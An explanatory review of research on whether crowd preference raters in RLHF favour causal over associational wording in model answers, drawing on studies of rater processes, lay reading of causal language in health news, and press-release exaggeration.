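# Whether crowd preference raters reward causal overstatement in model answers

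## What preference raters do and what counts as causal overstatement

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to produce text from a large body of writing. Its developers then adjust it using judgments about its answers. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called preference raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer that raters pick. Crowd raters are preference raters recruited without expertise in the subject.

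People often ask chatbots about causes, such as whether a food prevents a disease or whether smaller classes raise grades. The research behind the answer often shows only that two things are correlated. An answer overstates that research if it says that X causes Y rather than that X "is associated with" Y. If raters tend to prefer the overstated answer, perhaps because it sounds clearer or more useful, training on their choices could teach models to overstate research findings. No experiment published by October 2026 appears to have asked raters to choose between exactly these two kinds of answer, so the evidence comes from related work, much of it on health news and on how raters treat uncertain answers.

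### How a comparison is collected

A preference rater sees a question, or a conversation that ends in one, and compares two answers to it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces the screen that the AI company Anthropic used in its early work on Claude. The rater talks with the model, chooses between two candidate replies, and can add notes or rate the whole conversation. Some screens offer five grades, with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's had eight grades and no tie, so the rater had to favor one reply. Developers commonly reduce these grades to a plain A or B before training. A rater's choice then counts the same whether they found one answer slightly more readable or found the other answer false.

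For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people independently judged each of 40,476 pairs of answers and gave a reason in one or two sentences. The guidelines encouraged raters to check claims by web search and barred them from using language models. The team then kept the three judgments on each pair that were closest to each other, and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. This is a sensible way to remove careless work, but when four or five people rated a pair, it could also discard the judgment of a lone rater who marked an answer down for claiming a cause that the evidence did not show. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, did not filter workers by agreement in 2022. It chose them for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

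Preference datasets record little of this process. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference record as a prompt, two answers and a label for the winner. It also points out that a dataset can measure a preference for a feature only if the two answers differ on it. If both answers to a health question say "causes", or both say "is associated with", the choice doesn't show which wording the rater prefers. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need only be better than the other one, and both can be wrong.

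Raters mostly judge answers without seeing the research behind them. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found only two datasets in which the answers carried citations and people had clearly preferred one of two answers. These had 12,249 and 169 usable comparisons, and raters could open the cited sources in both. In other datasets, a rater who reads that a food prevents a disease must usually judge the claim from the sentence, some general knowledge and perhaps a search engine.

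Instructions could make up for some of this if they covered causal claims, but outsiders can rarely check whether they do. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says that buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions for every task, and that these normally stay inside the laboratory. A labelling guide that OpenAI released in 2022 was one of the first public examples. Hou and colleagues observe that many protocols don't fully specify the criteria for a good answer, especially when the raters are experts. The protocols' designers expect the reward model, which is trained on raters' choices to score answers, to learn the criteria by itself.

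Such a choice may not express a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot. In its analysis of RLHF data, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters were judging harm, not causal wording, but a rater who has never thought about the difference between "linked to" and "causes" still has to choose one answer or the other.

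### Who rates answers in 2026

Crowd workers and volunteers supplied the first general-purpose preference datasets, and people without special qualifications still do some of the rating. Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions rated answers for NVIDIA. The company required a relevant degree for questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and work experience for questions about code. It had no such requirement for general questions, which made up 46% of the set. A question about diet and mood could plausibly be classed as either science or general.

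Lambert writes that professional workforces now generate the data for the most popular models. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reported for CNN on Mercor, which supplies AI laboratories with tens of thousands of specialists in medicine, law, finance and other fields. One of them, the emergency physician Alice Chiao, described stepping in when an answer struck her as misleading or alarmist. Mercor's experts grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria drawn up with colleagues in the same field, so their task differs from simply picking the best answer.

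Expert raters are not always careful. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, from January 2026, reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, and a company spokeswoman admitted that some had used AI to critique the AI. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, from October 2026, a contractor on a leading laboratory's project recalled that the client cut the time for each task and that she and others were not paid for work that ran over. Raters who are not paid for extra time have little reason to look up a study.

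Ordinary users rate answers too. Visitors to Arena, a public site formerly named Chatbot Arena, compare two models' answers and can declare a tie. ChatGPT has also shown its users two replies side by side. Companies may train on such votes or use them only to measure their models. Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, including one of Arena votes and one of preferences from the forum site Reddit.

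Some raters are LLM judges, which are language models that compare or grade answers. The labels in two well-known datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, came from OpenAI's GPT-4. Such labels cost a fraction of what human labels do, according to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, which describes human data as noisier but less biased. A later chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that AI-made preference data performs comparably in academic work, but that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. An LLM judge may have no more information about the evidence than a hurried crowd rater. Hou and colleagues prompted the four LLM judges they tested to act as experts in scientific literature, but gave them no access to the cited papers.

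Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the labels used to train the latest models came from humans and how many from AI. A finding about crowd raters therefore applies to an unknown share of those labels.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B as the logistic function of the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

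P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 0.4, e^(−0.4) is about 0.67, and 1 / (1 + 0.67) is about 0.60, so the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 60 times in 100. Scores of 11.4 and 11.0 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters.

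Training a reward model reverses this calculation, inferring scores from observed choices. Suppose raters picked a causal answer over an otherwise identical associational one 60 times in 100. The score gap that best fits those choices is the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.40, or about 0.4, in favour of the causal answer. The gap is the same whether raters made those 60 choices because they valued the causal claim, liked the shorter sentence, or clicked that way by chance without noticing the difference. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

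### What it takes to show a cause

In an invented survey, researchers ask several thousand adults, once, how often they eat breakfast and how many depressive symptoms they have had lately. People who eat breakfast report fewer symptoms. In this example, the survey is the only evidence on the subject.

Breakfast and depressive symptoms are then associated, meaning that people who eat breakfast tend to have fewer symptoms. Eating breakfast might improve mood, but it is just as possible that depression takes away people's appetite or keeps them in bed past breakfast. Or people with steady jobs and enough money might both eat regularly and feel less depressed, even if breakfast has no effect on mood. A third factor that produces an association this way is called a confounder. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news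 and academic press releases*, set out the same possibilities for a correlation between wine and a disease. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, say this ambiguity is why scientific papers so often use "associated" and "linked".

The survey is an observational study, which records what people do without assigning them to do it. Analysts can compare people with similar incomes or jobs if the survey asked about them, but they cannot correct for something nobody measured. In a randomised trial, researchers would randomly assign people to eat or skip breakfast. With enough participants, the two groups would start out alike on average in income, mood and everything else, measured or not. If the breakfast group later reported fewer symptoms and chance was unlikely to explain the difference, breakfast would be the likely reason, though people dropping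 out or not following instructions can still distort the result.

Causes can be established without trials. No trial has randomly assigned people to smoke for thirty years, yet it is beyond reasonable doubt that smoking causes lung cancer. Many studies found the association in different populations, the risk rises with the number of cigarettes and falls after people quit, and tobacco smoke contains known carcinogens. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* makes the general point that a single observational study does not prove a cause, but many can build up the case. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, likewise allow that observational studies can support a causal conclusion if they are large and replicated and control for other factors. They also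 caution that later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, fail to confirm about half of the correlations behind causal claims in the media.

Causal overstatement is a claim that one thing changes another, made more strongly than the available evidence as a whole supports. A reader therefore can't tell from the verb alone whether an answer overstates. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is correct, and a chatbot that tells a smoker only of an "association" leaves out something important. A rater who picks the causal answer about smoking has judged well. A preference for causal wording counts as a bias towards overstatement only if it persists where the evidence is weak.

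Researchers on health news have used narrower standards, since nobody can review the whole literature behind hundreds of news stories. Sumner and colleagues compared each story with the journal article it reported, but warned that journal articles exaggerate too. Bratton and colleagues (2020) went by study type, counting a flat causal claim, or a claim that something "can cause" something else, as overstated if the data were observational. *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial of press release wording, applied a two-sided version that matched strong claims to experimental evidence and cautious claims to correlational evidence. These rules are workable but can give the wrong result. Under a rule based on study type, "smoking causes lung cancer" would count as overstated in a story about one more observational study, though the claim is true.

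### A scale of causal language

Sumner and colleagues sorted statements into seven levels to compare the strength of their claims. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) is a replication that used the same levels. The wine examples below come from the original study. The two right-hand columns are an added interpretation of each level and are not part of the scale.

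| Level, weakest first | Example | Relation claimed | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | none | none | none |
| Statement of no relation | none given | no relation | usually firm |
| Correlational | "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" | association | firm |
| Ambiguous | "drinking wine linked to cancer risk" | unclear | firm |
| Conditional causal | "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" | cause | hedged |
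| Can cause | "drinking wine can increase cancer risk" | cause, at least sometimes | firm |
| Unconditionally causal | "drinking wine increases cancer risk" | cause | firm |

For press releases and news, the coders read the title and first two sentences and assigned the level of the strongest statement there. The same group later merged the correlational, ambiguous and conditional levels because readers did not consistently rank one above another.

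The scale combines the type of relation claimed with the certainty of the claim. Changing "is associated with" to "increases" turns an association into a causal claim, while changing "might increase" to "increases" affects only the certainty. A single ranking from weak to strong is enough for finding exaggerated headlines, but it cannot separate raters' preference for causal claims from their preference for confident ones.

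### Four answers about breakfast

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether eating breakfast helps with depression, and the only evidence is the invented survey. The chatbot can claim either an association or a causal effect, and can state either claim confidently or tentatively, which gives four possible answers.

| | Firm | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Eating breakfast lowers depression. | Eating breakfast may lower depression. |
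| Associational | Eating breakfast is associated with lower depression. | Eating breakfast may be associated with lower depression. |

The word "may" is a hedge, a word or phrase that lowers the certainty a speaker expresses without changing what is being claimed. "May lower depression" is still a causal claim about breakfast, stated as a possibility. "Is associated with" contains no hedge. It describes a pattern, which a speaker with good survey data can state with full confidence.

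Of the four answers, only the firm causal one clearly overstates the survey's finding. The firm associational answer fits the survey, and the hedged associational answer is more cautious than necessary if the survey was sound. The hedged causal answer is harder to classify. Bratton and colleagues (2020) did not count "may" and "might" claims as overstated, and a survey doesn't rule out that breakfast helps. But the answer gives only one of several possible explanations, and a person deciding whether to start eating breakfast might well take it as advice.

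Any of the four could also include a design caveat, which states what kind of study the claim is based on and what that study cannot show, for example, "This comes from a survey, which cannot show whether breakfast itself makes the difference." Such a caveat can be worded as firmly as the claim beside it, and it gives the reader more information about the evidence than "may" does.

Most existing evidence on raters concerns certainty. The features that Movva and colleagues extracted from preference data include "expresses uncertainty/deflects instead of a direct answer" and "gives a definitive, unqualified answer". Both of the firm breakfast answers could count as definitive, so a preference for definitive answers would not show which of them a rater would choose. A choice of "lowers depression" over "may be associated with lower depression" would not show whether the rater preferred the causal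 claim or the certainty, because the pair differs in both. A test of causal wording alone would have raters choose between "lowers depression" and "is associated with lower depression" in otherwise identical answers.

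## Whether lay readers notice the difference between causal and associational wording

Raters can knowingly reward causal overstatement only if they read "Eating breakfast lowers depression" as a stronger claim than "Eating breakfast is associated with lower depression." Researchers have tested how headline readers, students and online survey participants understand such wording, but apparently not how people understand it when rating chatbot answers. The results depend heavily on what the researchers asked people to do with the sentences.

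### Which phrases readers tell apart

*How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants rated or ranked headlines, such as "being breast fed makes children behave better", by how much one thing caused the other. Participants judged direct statements with "makes" or "increases" to be the most causal, followed by statements with "can make" or "can increase". They placed "might cause", "linked" and "associated with" lowest, and did not consistently distinguish between these three.

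According to The Psychologist, study participants treated "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable, although style guides treat "may" as stronger than the other two. They rated headlines with these words as no more causal than a purely correlational headline, and sometimes as less causal.

On this evidence, most readers would rank "lowers depression" above the other three breakfast answers. They would not reliably rank "may lower depression" above "is associated with lower depression", although only the first makes a causal claim. Perhaps "may" weakens the causal claim so much that readers treat it like an association, or they read "associated" as a cautious way of saying "causes".

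The task probably helped readers notice the difference, because being asked to rank headlines by causation told them what to look for. Preference raters are usually told only to pick the better answer.

When researchers ask instead whether people agree with a claim, the differences shrink. *Correlation or causation?* (Busch, 2026) describes an experiment at Arizona State University about Tylenol, a brand of painkiller, and autism. A poll had found that many Americans believed Tylenol use increases the risk of autism, and news outlets often reported this as a belief that Tylenol causes autism. The researchers compared agreement with three phrasings: "causes", "increases risk" and "a mere link". Participants agreed with all three at similar rates, although the researchers had expected more agreement with weaker claims. The exception was participants with a college degree, who were less likely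 to agree with "causes".

Similar agreement with the three phrases doesn't prove that people read them alike. Someone who believes that Tylenol causes autism can accept all three, and someone who thinks there is no link can reject all three. Only a person who believes in a link but doubts that Tylenol causes it has reason to answer differently from one phrase to another, and perhaps few people hold that view. Similarly, a rater who already believes that breakfast is good for people may think both breakfast sentences are true, and then has no reason to prefer either for its accuracy.

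*Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies* (Seifert, Harrington and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Xiong and colleagues with participants from a crowdsourcing site. They saw figures in which students who often ate breakfast had higher grades. Between 67% and 76% accepted the causal claim that students would get higher grades if they ate breakfast more often, and an average of 85% accepted the associational claim that students who eat breakfast more often tend to have higher grades. Some participants evidently saw a difference between these claims, but most accepted both.

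People who assess research for a living don't agree on the meaning of "association" either. In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, reviewers graded the phrases that connect an exposure to an outcome in the abstracts of health studies. The most common connecting word was "associate", which appeared in 45.7% of abstracts, yet reviewers rated the connecting language as having no causal implication in only 13.8%. Over half of the reviewers thought that "association" implied at least some causation, so a crowd rater who reads "is associated with" as causal interprets it as many experts do.

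### Causal conclusions from associational sentences

Gershman and Ullman removed the influence of prior belief by writing sentences about things that don't exist. In their first study, 200 Americans recruited online read statements such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben", or the same statement with single letters in place of the names, and chose which thing more likely caused the other. Participants named the second thing as the cause in 77% of answers about the invented names and 62% of answers about the letters. The choices should have split evenly if "associated" suggested no direction.

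That tendency disappeared in the next study, in which another 200 people read a mixture of plain statements and fuller ones. The fuller statements said that one thing "is associated with" a higher or lower risk or probability of another. After reading these, people chose the first thing as the cause 82% to 94% of the time.

Both studies forced people to name a cause, and some may have done so only because they had to. A third study therefore let 100 people answer that a third factor was involved and the two things had no direct connection. For the plain statement, just over half chose the third factor, while 47% still chose a direct cause. For the fuller statements, people still favoured the first thing as the cause. The third study didn't let people answer that they couldn't tell, although the statements justify no stronger answer. Gershman and Ullman also allow that some participants may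 have read a statement about risk as one about probabilities, which can be asymmetric even without causation.

The associational breakfast answer resembles the fuller statements because it gives a direction ("lower depression") and mentions breakfast first. "Breakfast habits and depression are associated" would probably suggest a cause to fewer readers. Replacing "lowers" with "is associated with lower" makes the answer correct, but may not change a rater's interpretation much.

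Real research summaries give readers more information than one sentence about Themaglin. In August 2026, Isch, Dörr and colleagues published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that combined a count of causal language in social science articles with an experiment on readers. Silicon Canals reports that 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree each read one of 28 real abstracts from leading journals. The abstracts described cross-sectional studies, which, like the breakfast survey, collected data at a single point in time and did not assign anyone to a treatment. Four groups of participants read different versions of the abstracts and later summarised the study in their own words.

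| Version of the abstract | Readers | Share who wrote a causal summary |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 216 | 71.3% |
| Original, with a note that the study was cross-sectional and could not by itself establish a cause | 229 | 64.2% |
| Original, with the note and feedback labelled as coming from AI | 202 | 59.4% |
| Rewritten in associational wording | 240 | 49.6% |

The remaining 218 people answered questions about their beliefs before reading an abstract, and again afterwards.

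Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that the study provided causal evidence. The associational rewrite lowered their agreement by an estimated 0.3 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.43), according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*. The note about the study's design lowered it by 0.4 (0.19 to 0.56). The researchers call these effects medium-sized. The intervals overlap substantially, so it isn't clear that the note worked better than the rewrite. In every group, average agreement stayed on the "agree" side of the scale.

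The summaries were harder to change. The note alone did not significantly reduce causal summaries, though the rewrite and the AI feedback both did. The associational rewrite cut causal summaries by about 22 percentage points compared with the original, but half the people who read it still described a cause that their abstract had not claimed. Some of the reduction may also come from people copying "is associated with" into their summaries without understanding how it differs from "causes".

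The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* also asked readers, indirectly, whether changing the first variable would change the outcome. Their answers did not differ significantly between the original abstract and any of the other versions. People who had read an abstract answered only slightly differently from people who answered before reading anything. The paper's summary says that causal phrasing made people more likely to believe findings were causal, which fits the results of the direct question better than the results of this one. The null result doesn't prove that wording has no influence on beliefs about change, but it suggests that people relied mostly on what they already thought. A rater who wants to know whether to start eating breakfast may take the same advice from an answer with associational wording as from one with causal wording.

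Each participant in this experiment read a single version, whereas a preference rater sees two answers together, and this difference could matter a lot. If one answer uses "lowers" and the other uses "is associated with lower", some raters may notice a contrast they would have missed in either sentence alone. But most pairs of model answers also differ in length, layout, examples and tone, so a rater can easily overlook a single verb.

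### When the answer also gives a mechanism

Chatbots often explain why a finding might be true. An answer about breakfast could add that a morning meal steadies blood sugar, which helps mood. Such an explanation makes the answer more informative if it is right, but it may also persuade the reader that the research showed a cause.

*Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* reports a randomized experiment in a large online data analysis course in January 2013. Students had learned to distinguish an inferential analysis, which describes an association in a wider population, from a causal one, which estimates how changing one thing affects another. A quiz question then described a survey that found a strong relationship between smoking and lung cancer. A randomly chosen group of students also read a sentence explaining that cigarette smoke contains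 known carcinogens, which make lung cells cancerous. The correct label was "inferential" in both cases, because the extra sentence added no data.

The students saw different sets of answer options. Among the 5,088 who chose from one set, 16.6% called the analysis causal when it came without the explanation and 31.8% did when it came with the explanation. The other two sets that included "causal" produced similar gaps. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a later class, the gaps ranged from 14 to 20 percentage points.

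Knowing that smoking causes lung cancer may have influenced some students' answers. The researchers expect that the explanation would have had a smaller effect with a less familiar example. They also describe their added sentence as forceful because it mentioned known carcinogens, and a more tentative explanation might have convinced fewer people. About 60% of the students who read the added sentence still chose the correct label, but they had just studied the definitions.

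The experiment suggests that a careful verb may not be enough to keep raters from reading a model answer causally. "Eating breakfast is associated with lower depression" describes the survey correctly, but when the sentence about blood sugar follows it, many raters could read the whole answer as saying that breakfast helps. If both answers in a pair include the mechanism, they will seem closer in meaning, and raters will have less reason to choose between them based on how causal they sound. If only one includes it, a rater may prefer that answer because it explains more, whichever verb it uses. The researchers suggest adding a warning against a causal reading after any explanation, but they did not test one.

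### Training, skill and what a rating conceals

Seifert and colleagues studied 97 third- and fourth-year college students who had taken statistics and were enrolled in a psychological research methods course. One exercise described a report that 84% of workers in the best-paid jobs had taken a second algebra course at school. Based on this report, 20 American states made the course a graduation requirement. Most of the students (63%) called this a good decision, although bright or ambitious teenagers might both take more algebra and earn more later.

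When students saw a diagram in which being smart led both to taking algebra and to getting a better job, 79% of those who had endorsed the causal claim said the diagram made sense, as did 90% of those who had rejected the claim. It seems the students could consider a confounder when shown one but did not think of one unprompted.

In another task, students judged short news stories that drew causal conclusions from surveys. One story reported that students who listened to music while studying got higher exam scores, and advised others to do the same. Before the algebra exercise, 48% of the students rated the evidence's support for the causal claim above the midpoint of the scale. But some students' ratings did not match their written comments. One student gave a study the highest mark for quality but wrote that it was "bad—makes causation claims". Another gave a study four out of five on both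 quality and support, then wrote that a correlational study can't determine cause.

Seifert and colleagues suggest that such students rated whether the evidence was consistent with the claim, while knowing that it was also consistent with other explanations. Something similar could happen when people rate model answers. A rater may notice that "lowers depression" overstates the evidence and choose that answer anyway because it is better organised or answers the question sooner. Written reasons of the kind NVIDIA collected could reveal the objection if the rater mentioned it.

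The algebra exercise also served as a lesson because it presented students with possible alternative causes. Afterwards, the share of students who gave more than one sound criticism of a causal claim rose from 31% to 47%, and the improvement lasted a week. The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from practice with the task.

Scientific training doesn't guarantee that people notice causal wording, and results vary widely between classes. Seifert and colleagues cite work by Norris and colleagues in which only about a third of college students could tell causal statements from correlational ones in science texts. They also cite an introductory psychology class in which students misread correlational findings 28% of the time at first and 7% by the end of term.

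General skill with numbers seems to help only a little. Perrin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, gave students at the University of Oklahoma excerpts from real news articles about correlational findings. The students then judged statements such as "According to the article, watching a lot of TV causes dementia". Among the 200 students in the first study, scores on a numeracy test had almost no direct correlation with causal misreading (−0.08). Scores on a test of scientific reasoning correlated more strongly (−0.28), with better reasoners making fewer mistakes. Because numerate students also tended to reason better about science, numeracy was weakly and indirectly linked to reading the articles correctly.

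Two thirds of those students failed one of two attention checks, which casts some doubt on the first study's figures. A second study with 342 students found a similar pattern. Students often didn't realise they were wrong, and on average their confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by 29 percentage points. Crowd raters with the same overconfidence would see little need to look anything up.

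Perrin and colleagues estimate that 70% to 75% of American adults would misread articles like these as causal. This is a rough guess, because it combines national norms for numeracy with results on two articles from students at one university. In their first study, students who read the articles as causal were more willing to act on them, for example by watching less television or advising friends to. Prior beliefs could explain this, since someone who already thinks television is harmful might both see the article as causal and plan to watch less. Isch and colleagues, who assigned the wording at random, found that it had no clear effect on beliefs about what would happen if something changed.

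### Two explanations for the same choice

Suppose a large group of raters picked "Eating breakfast lowers depression" over "Eating breakfast is associated with lower depression" 60 times in 100. They may have noticed that the first sentence makes a stronger claim and preferred it because it seemed clearer, more useful or more confident. Or they may not have noticed the overstatement and chosen for another reason, such as length, since the first sentence has four words and the second has seven.

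A crowd could also include both raters who notice the difference and raters who don't. If a quarter noticed it and nine in ten of those chose "lowers", while everyone else split evenly, 60% of the crowd would choose "lowers" (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60). A crowd in which nobody noticed the difference could produce the same 60% if most people slightly preferred short sentences.

The two hypotheses make different predictions for other pairs of breakfast answers. The table assumes that the answers in each pair are otherwise identical, except in the last row, and that sentence length has no effect. The predictions are inferences from the studies above, and nobody appears to have tested them.

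| Pair of answers | If raters like the overstatement | If raters don't notice it |
|---|---|---|
| "Lowers" against "is associated with lower" | "Lowers" wins clearly | Close to an even split |
| "May lower" against "is associated with lower" | Close to an even split, since readers rate these phrases as similarly causal | Close to an even split |
| "Lowers" against "is associated with lower", each followed by the blood-sugar explanation | "Lowers" wins by less | Close to an even split |
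| "Lowers" in a muddled answer against "is associated with lower" in a clear one | "Lowers" makes up for some of the muddle | The clear answer wins by as much as it would if both used the same verb |

Asking raters afterwards what each answer claimed about breakfast would help separate the hypotheses. Comparing "lowers" with "may lower" would not, since those answers differ only in certainty. Under the first hypothesis, the preference for "lowers" should come mainly from people who can explain that it makes the stronger claim. Under the second, people who think the two answers say the same thing should prefer "lowers" just as often. Some raters may also notice the difference and favour the associational answer because it is more accurate, as the college graduates in the Tylenol experiment might. In a mixed crowd, their choices could cancel out those of people who like the stronger claim,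 producing an even split even though both groups have a preference.

Whether raters like overstatement or don't notice it affects how developers can train a more careful model. If raters like it, a model that writes "is associated with" will lose comparisons for being accurate, and developers will have to accept lower ratings or change how they collect them. If raters don't notice it, developers could correct the verb and lose almost no approval, as long as the answer stayed as short, clear and direct as before.

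## Whether causal wording makes science reports more attractive

If people like causal claims for their own sake, reporters and readers should prefer science stories that turn an association into a cause over more careful ones. Reporters pick a few studies out of many, and readers stay with the stories that interest them. Someone can doubt a headline and still want to read on, so interest in a story doesn't mean a reader believes it. But preference raters also respond to what appeals to them, so if causal wording strongly attracts reporters and readers, it is more likely to attract raters too.

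### Coverage of exaggerated press releases

Much health news begins with a press release, a short account of a study that a university or journal sends to reporters. Sumner and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. Coders rated the main claim of each text on the seven-level scale of causal language. They counted a release as exaggerated if its claim ranked higher on the scale than the journal article's. They then checked whether the study received any news coverage and, if so, whether that coverage was exaggerated too.

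The team examined causal claims only in the 182 releases about correlational research, and a third of those releases exaggerated the causal claim. When a release exaggerated, 81% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. Most of the overstatement was therefore already in the text reporters received.

Sumner and colleagues had expected exaggeration to bring more coverage. The table gives the share of releases that led to at least one news story in their study and in two later ones. It also gives 95% confidence intervals for the difference where the researchers reported them.

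| Press releases | Exaggerated | Not exaggerated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| British universities, 2011 | 57% | 50% | 7 points (−9 to 22) |
| British universities, 2014 and 2015 | 57% | 56% | 1 point (−19 to 21) |
| Dutch universities, 2015 | 71% | 49% | 22 points |

Among releases in the 2011 sample that made the news, exaggerated ones also led to no more stories than the others (an average of 2.7 each, against 2.8). The second row comes from the replication by Bratton and colleagues (2019), who drew 348 releases from the same universities and had two people code every text. Their percentages are estimates that adjust for the grouping of releases by university. In the raw count, 58 of the 154 releases about correlational research got any news coverage, which is well below either estimate. The Cardiff University group reanalysed the 2011 data using only the distinctions that readers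 reliably make between causal phrases, and still found no detectable gain in coverage from exaggeration.

These intervals are wide. An increase in coverage from 50% to 60% due to causal claims would fall well within both, so the British studies rule out only a large advantage for causal wording.

In contrast, the Dutch study *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* (Schat, Bossema and colleagues, 2018) found that exaggerated releases were 1.45 times as likely to make the news as those that did not exaggerate (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.04). It compared 21 exaggerated releases with 85 others, and the press covered 15 of the 21. Had the press ignored one of those 15, the same calculation would give an interval of about 0.93 to 1.96, which includes 1, or no difference. The Dutch estimate also lies near the upper end of both British intervals, so the three studies don't clearly conflict.

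None of these studies compared the same press release with and without exaggeration. Press officers might exaggerate most when a finding is dull, which would hide any extra coverage that exaggeration brings. They might also exaggerate more when a finding is exciting, and then exaggerated releases would get more coverage even if the wording made no difference.

### A trial of edited press releases

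An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the wording at random. *Claims of causality in health news* describes a trial in which nine British press offices sent in their health releases shortly before issuing them, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 releases to four groups.

One edit matched the headline and main claims to the evidence, using hedged or associational wording for observational studies and firm causal wording for experiments. The other added a sentence about what the study design could show. Some releases got both. Control releases got an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could accept, alter or refuse any suggestion. Coders who didn't know which edits a release had received then assessed 2,257 news stories.

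| Suggested edit | Releases | News headlines matching the evidence | Main news claims matching the evidence | Releases with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant word change | 89 | 52% | 59% | 54% |
| Claims matched to evidence | 64 | 49% | 59% | 60% |
| Sentence about study design | 79 | 52% | 62% | 57% |
| Both | 80 | 62% | 65% | 50% |

Overall, 56% of headlines matched the evidence when the researchers had suggested edits to align the claims with it, against 52% when they hadn't. The difference was statistically significant, but it came from the group with both edits. Headlines in the group that got only this edit matched the evidence slightly less often than those in the control group. For the main claims in the stories, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

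Coverage was 55% both with and without matched claims. This is weak evidence that careful wording doesn't reduce coverage, because the final releases differed too little between groups for the trial to have much chance of detecting an effect. Where the researchers had suggested matching main claims to the evidence, 91% of them matched, compared with 82% elsewhere. Many press offices had already begun writing more cautiously, and they turned down 59% of the suggested headline changes and 40% of the suggested changes to main claims.

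The researchers therefore also compared releases by their final wording, regardless of their assigned group. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% when it didn't. Coverage was again nearly equal, at 58% and 60%, although the paper's abstract and results section assign these figures to opposite groups. This comparison loses the benefit of random assignment. It also combines observational studies with experiments, although about 72% of the releases were observational and coverage of those followed a similar pattern.

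Releases that ended up with a sentence about study design got more coverage than those without (66% against 52%), but releases randomly assigned to receive one did not (53% against 56%). Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, had found a similar advantage in a larger collection of university and journal releases. Among those about correlational research, 63% of releases with a caveat about causation made the news, against 47% of those without. Perhaps press officers take more care over studies they expect reporters to notice, in which case caveats would be associated with coverage without increasing it.

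### Caveats and the interest of readers

Coverage depends on editors, deadlines and the day's other news. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) asked people about the texts directly in four experiments, reported in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*.

In the first experiment, 164 online participants read nine short science stories, one headlined "Extra testosterone reduces empathy". Some stories ended by saying that the scientists wanted more research before generalising, and some of these also gave a specific reason. Participants rated either how confident the researchers seemed or how interesting the story was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The general caveat lowered perceived confidence by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19. Interest ratings changed by less than half a point. Another group found the stories with caveats just as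 easy to understand as those without.

To check whether the interest scale was too crude to detect an effect, the researchers gave 100 people under 25 two stories meant to appeal to them and two meant to bore them. The appealing stories scored 10 points higher for interest, while adding a caveat made a difference of 0.2 points. Across all the interest ratings, the data were over ten times as likely if caveats had no effect as if they had an effect of the size psychologists often find, though a very small effect remains possible.

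Readers didn't need to understand a caveat to respond to it. One experiment used nonsense caveats, which opened with words such as "One caveat to the findings" and continued with an irrelevant detail about brain activity. These lowered perceived confidence by about 6 points but didn't significantly change interest. Raters might likewise treat a sentence saying that an answer rests on a survey as a sign of doubt, without working out what a survey cannot show.

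The caveats in these three experiments left the causal headline unchanged. The fourth experiment varied the causal wording itself and is the closest published test of its appeal. Bott and colleagues put 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom for 40 minutes and asked which of 16 releases about correlational studies deserved a news article. Each release came in a strong version ("Extra testosterone reduces empathy") or a weak one, which used either "may reduce" or "linked to lower". Half also carried a caveat that such studies cannot establish cause and effect. Neither the wording nor the caveat had a detectable effect on the students' choices.

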